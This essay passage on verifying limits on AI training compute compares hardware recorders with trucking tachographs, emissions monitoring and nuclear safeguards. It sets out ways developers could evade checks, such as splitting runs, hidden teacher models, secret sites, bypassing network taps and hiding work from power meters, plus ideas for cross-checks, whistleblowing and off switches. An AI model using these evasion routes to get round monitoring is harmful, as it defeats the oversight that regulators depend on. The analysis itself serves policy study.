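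Mislabelling doesn't require a secret building. As with ghosting, the record can mislead even if every entry in it is true. A developer could split a large run into smaller ones. It could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this use of a teacher model among the known loopholes. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the AI Act may cover models that a company keeps to itself. To enforce the Act in such a case, the Commission would still have to learn that the teacher model existed.

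False inputs would be the equivalent of the gearbox simulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only on systems whose owners weren't trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise training as other work.

The best reason to doubt the prediction is that secret sites may be too small to be worth using. A truck driver could work illegal hours in the same truck, but a developer who avoids the monitored clusters gives up most of the available compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that violators will prefer monitored clusters for this reason. They might then put a great deal of effort into attacking the recorders. Mislabelling a run would probably still be easier than breaking into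 a sealed enclosure, so this objection applies mainly to undeclared chips.

### Self-certified recorders will be weak

If compute owners or chipmakers certify their own recorders, outside testers will find ways to alter the records on more of those recorders than on independently certified ones. The prediction is wrong if testers with the same time and access to both kinds find no difference. It is an inference from American electronic logging devices (ELDs), which the government listed for years without testing.

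AI rules have so far relied on self-reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United Kingdom and a since-revoked American order depended on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that auditors review a cloud company's billing and allocation records, but the company would still calculate the compute figures itself.

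The comparison with ELDs may be unfair to the AI industry. Many ELD suppliers were small firms that could reopen under another name, whereas the few companies that make advanced AI chips have reputations to protect. Cloud companies also bill customers for chip-hours, which gives them a commercial reason to count those hours accurately, but this reason doesn't apply when a developer trains on its own chips.

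Reputation doesn't prevent mistakes either. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Academics they interviewed said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The most likely weakness in a self-certified AI recorder is therefore an overlooked flaw, rather than the falsification that some ELD suppliers allegedly offered as a service.

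### A missing log must cost more than an honest one

Owners who are charged on a high assumed figure when logs are missing will lose fewer hours of data than owners who only have to explain the gap. The prediction is wrong if both groups lose the same share of hours. It is an inference from the market in particulate emissions in Surat, where plants that faced such charges began reporting sooner than plants that didn't.

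For AI, the verifier could assume that every chip ran at peak speed throughout a gap in the logs. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, a 28-hour gap would count as about 10^25 FLOP. If the chips had actually run at 40 per cent utilisation, an accurate log would have shown about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Filling gaps in a record with the highest possible value may not work for AI rules. A power plant charged for tons of SO2 it never emitted can buy allowances to cover them. Most proposed AI rules instead set a limit or require approval, and a developer charged with operations it never ran has no model to submit for approval. If the verifier treated the charge as a violation, it would punish a network fault as severely as a secret training run. Rules on training data or safety tests also have no highest possible value to substitute for missing records.

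The consequence might therefore have to take another form, such as an inspection at the owner's expense. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, pause a cluster or impose a partial penalty. These responses would treat accidental failures more fairly than an automatic charge would. But they also leave the verifier free to do nothing, as the regulator in Gujarat did after many high readings.

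### Cross-checks will catch more than stronger casings

Verifiers will discover more hidden training runs through contradictions in electricity, chip-purchase or network records than through opened casings and failed signatures. This prediction would be wrong if casings and signatures revealed the majority. Baker and colleagues propose checking all three kinds of record, but the prediction that these checks will find more is an inference from European trucking, where impossible distances exposed most tampering.

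The evidence on electricity metering is discouraging. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work an owner could hide from a power meter. Unlike the CO2 from a ton of carbon in coal, the energy a chip uses per operation isn't fixed. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format (how the chip stores each number) and partly on the numbers it multiplied.

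Checking the number format narrows the range of possible energy use but still leaves room for hidden work. Operations on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. If an owner runs the declared work at 1.10, the verifier still has to allow for 2.19, because an honest run might use that much. The difference of 1.09 picojoules is enough for about two hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy use measured. The hidden work also needs spare time on the chip, so it can't run if the chip is fully occupied.

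In one test, the researchers matched an honest run with a cheating run that used the same total energy. The cheating run did hidden work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The table shows their upper limits, with each row adding a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows besides the total energy | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
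| The energy that the declared work needs, from repeating it | 34% |
| That any hidden work resembles two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| That the chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Repeating the work helps this much only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which verifiers don't yet have a usable way to check.

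Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s and give no figure for a whole data centre. As a rough guide, 5.9 per cent of the yearly capacity of 100,000 H100s is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, or 19 times the EU threshold. The 1,000 secret chips in the earlier example would use 0.4 per cent of the full yearly capacity. A power meter could expose a cluster training at full speed while supposedly idle, but it would miss a 1 per cent error.

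Chip purchases are a more promising source, because few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They also report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Records that start at the factory would be better than tracing chips afterwards, but they would cover only new chips.

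Network taps have a different gap, because they cover only the clusters they are attached to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) leaves undeclared clusters outside its scope. Chip records could help find them, so the two sources are more useful together than alone.

The prediction could still fail if owners encrypt their traffic, buy chips through intermediaries and adjust their energy use. Inspectors might then have only physical evidence of tampering.

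### Someone must act when the recorder goes dark

An owner that disconnects its recorder will carry on training unless an authority quickly takes away something it needs. I infer this prediction from North Korea, which cut the seals almost four years before the UN imposed broad sanctions. The prediction is wrong if owners regularly reconnect their recorders without outside pressure.

When the IAEA warned about Iran's centrifuge workshops, it could allow three to four weeks before a gap became serious. An AI verifier would have much less time, because at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

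The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These penalties could come long after the training run has finished. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a faster response, in which the operator of a monitored site cuts the power to all its chips from one point. They leave open who would decide to cut the power and what would make the threat credible.

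The main reason to expect companies to behave better than Iran is that they are easier to coerce than states. Police can enter a company's data centre, and chipmakers can refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. Boulton and Watt had most of their leverage before they delivered an engine, but a chipmaker regains it whenever the company orders more chips. None of this helps much if the owner is a government or is protected by one.

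### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Some differences from trucking make AI training rules easier to enforce. Inspectors have to watch hundreds of thousands of truck companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres of any kind above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

Resident inspectors would add little to the cost of a site this size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $3 billion at $30,000 a chip, the price that Baker and colleagues use. At an illustrative $300,000 a year each, ten inspectors would cost $3 million a year, a thousandth of the price of the chips. They could notice new cables or a locked room that isn't on the plans, and because they would always be there, the owner couldn't prepare for them as Berkshire Power prepared for its annual test. They might become too friendly with their hosts, so the verifier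 would need to rotate them. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies would need different skills, because they would study models instead of inspecting the site.

But an AI developer could gain far more from cheating than a haulage company could. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion. If a secret training run would earn it an extra $5 billion, cheating would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger deterrent, but a developer might doubt that the Commission would impose that penalty.

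AI hardware also changes quickly. Tachograph inspectors had years to learn each new fraud, and a truck's gearbox works much like the previous model's. The energy measurements by Kimpson and colleagues apply to a chip that NVIDIA launched in 2020, and a verifier would have to repeat them for each new chip and perhaps after each major software change.

Trade secrets are a greater obstacle than in the earlier cases. A chimney reading reveals little that a competitor could use, whereas a full record of a training run contains the data, the code and the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them while the originals stay in place, so a verifier can't recover a stolen or prohibited model the way inspectors might recover missing plutonium.

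AI developers also write the software that the recorder is supposed to monitor, and some design their own chips. Shavit's snapshot scheme relies on the chipmaker to sign the recorder's firmware. Google designs AI chips and trains models on them, so under that scheme it would sign the firmware for the recorder that monitors its own training.

The most serious difference from the earlier cases is that AI rules may cover a model's goals. A government might forbid developers from training models to deceive their users. A recorder could preserve the training data and rewards, but somebody would have to judge what the model had learned from them. Deception is not a physical quantity, so a satellite or power meter could not measure it to check the record. The earlier cases therefore offer useful guidance on limits to compute but very little on rules about goals.

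### When top management orders the tampering

At Berkshire Power, the general manager both certified the emissions reports and ordered the tampering. AI companies could have the same problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company's management bodies oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power those roles receive. This division may restrain a reckless project team, but it offers little protection if the chief executive wants to hide a training run.

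Managers who order tampering still need other people to carry it out. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Far fewer people might know about the tampering. The account of the groups below is inference, except for the checks on chip designs, which Baker and colleagues' interviewee described.

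| Method | Staff who would probably have to know |
|---|---|
| Declaring one large run as several small ones | The researchers who planned it and whoever files the declaration |
| Bypassing a network tap | Data-centre technicians and network engineers |
| Running a secret site | Chip buyers, builders, electricians and accountants |
| Altering a chip's design | Designers and factory staff, with several layers of approval |

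If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when a hundred people know but only 18 per cent when ten do. Managers would choose the ten most loyal, so the real chance could be lower. Mislabelling needs the fewest accomplices of the methods in the table, which makes it the most worrying.

Automation could shrink the group further. If AI systems do the engineering, a few executives might be able to run the whole scheme. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to refuse to take part in a violation and to report it. Someone would have to remove that behaviour before using the systems to cheat, and that person could become a witness.

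People who report violations need protection from the employer they accuse. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law, which forbids retaliation, to reports of breaches of the Act. A false notification about a model would be a breach, but tampering with a recorder that no law requires might not be.

Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so that an engineer who knew of a large run could check whether it had been declared. They suggest regular meetings between staff and the verifier, which would make it harder for managers to suppress reports. If everyone attended, going to a meeting wouldn't identify an informant. The verifier could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

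Leniency for companies that disclose tampering, as in the Berkshire Power case, would give cloud companies and data-centre contractors a reason to confess before anyone else did. This incentive would be weaker in a country whose government had ordered the tampering and was watching the staff.

### Surveillance and the off switch

To distinguish permitted from forbidden training, a recorder has to collect information about how people use their computers. Critics fear that this would expose trade secrets and customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes the danger that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, or that an oppressive government would use a register of chips against its opponents.

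The usual reply is to monitor only very large users, but the size threshold may fall. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out ordinary users and most university research. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, regulators will have reasons to monitor smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list one agreement, proposed by researchers at MIRI, that would already require monitoring for groups of more than 16 H100s.

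Another reply is that the verifier needn't see the data, because hashes and closed rooms can limit what it learns to whether a run followed the rules. This is a good answer for simple rules that software can check, but a weaker one when human inspectors need to investigate an odd result, because they learn a little more with each question they ask.

A separate objection concerns the off switch. Some designs would make a chip depend on a licence that an authority renews, and in one, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. The United States dominates the group of countries that could control such licences, so importing countries would give a foreign government power over their industries. Supporters reply that a shutdown could require the consent of several governments, as a change of rules would in Petrie and Aarne's design. But if four out of five had to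 agree, any two could protect a violator by refusing.

A recorder doesn't need to be able to shut down what it monitors. The IAEA can't remotely disable a nuclear plant, and a tachograph doesn't stop the truck when a driver exceeds the legal hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends tamper-evident devices on the IAEA model, which would leave the decision to punish with governments and courts. Owners could then contest a shutdown before it happened. But a court might need months, and a large cluster could finish a prohibited run in three days. An emergency order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within a week would reduce the delay, and inspectors already on the site could check whether the owner had obeyed.
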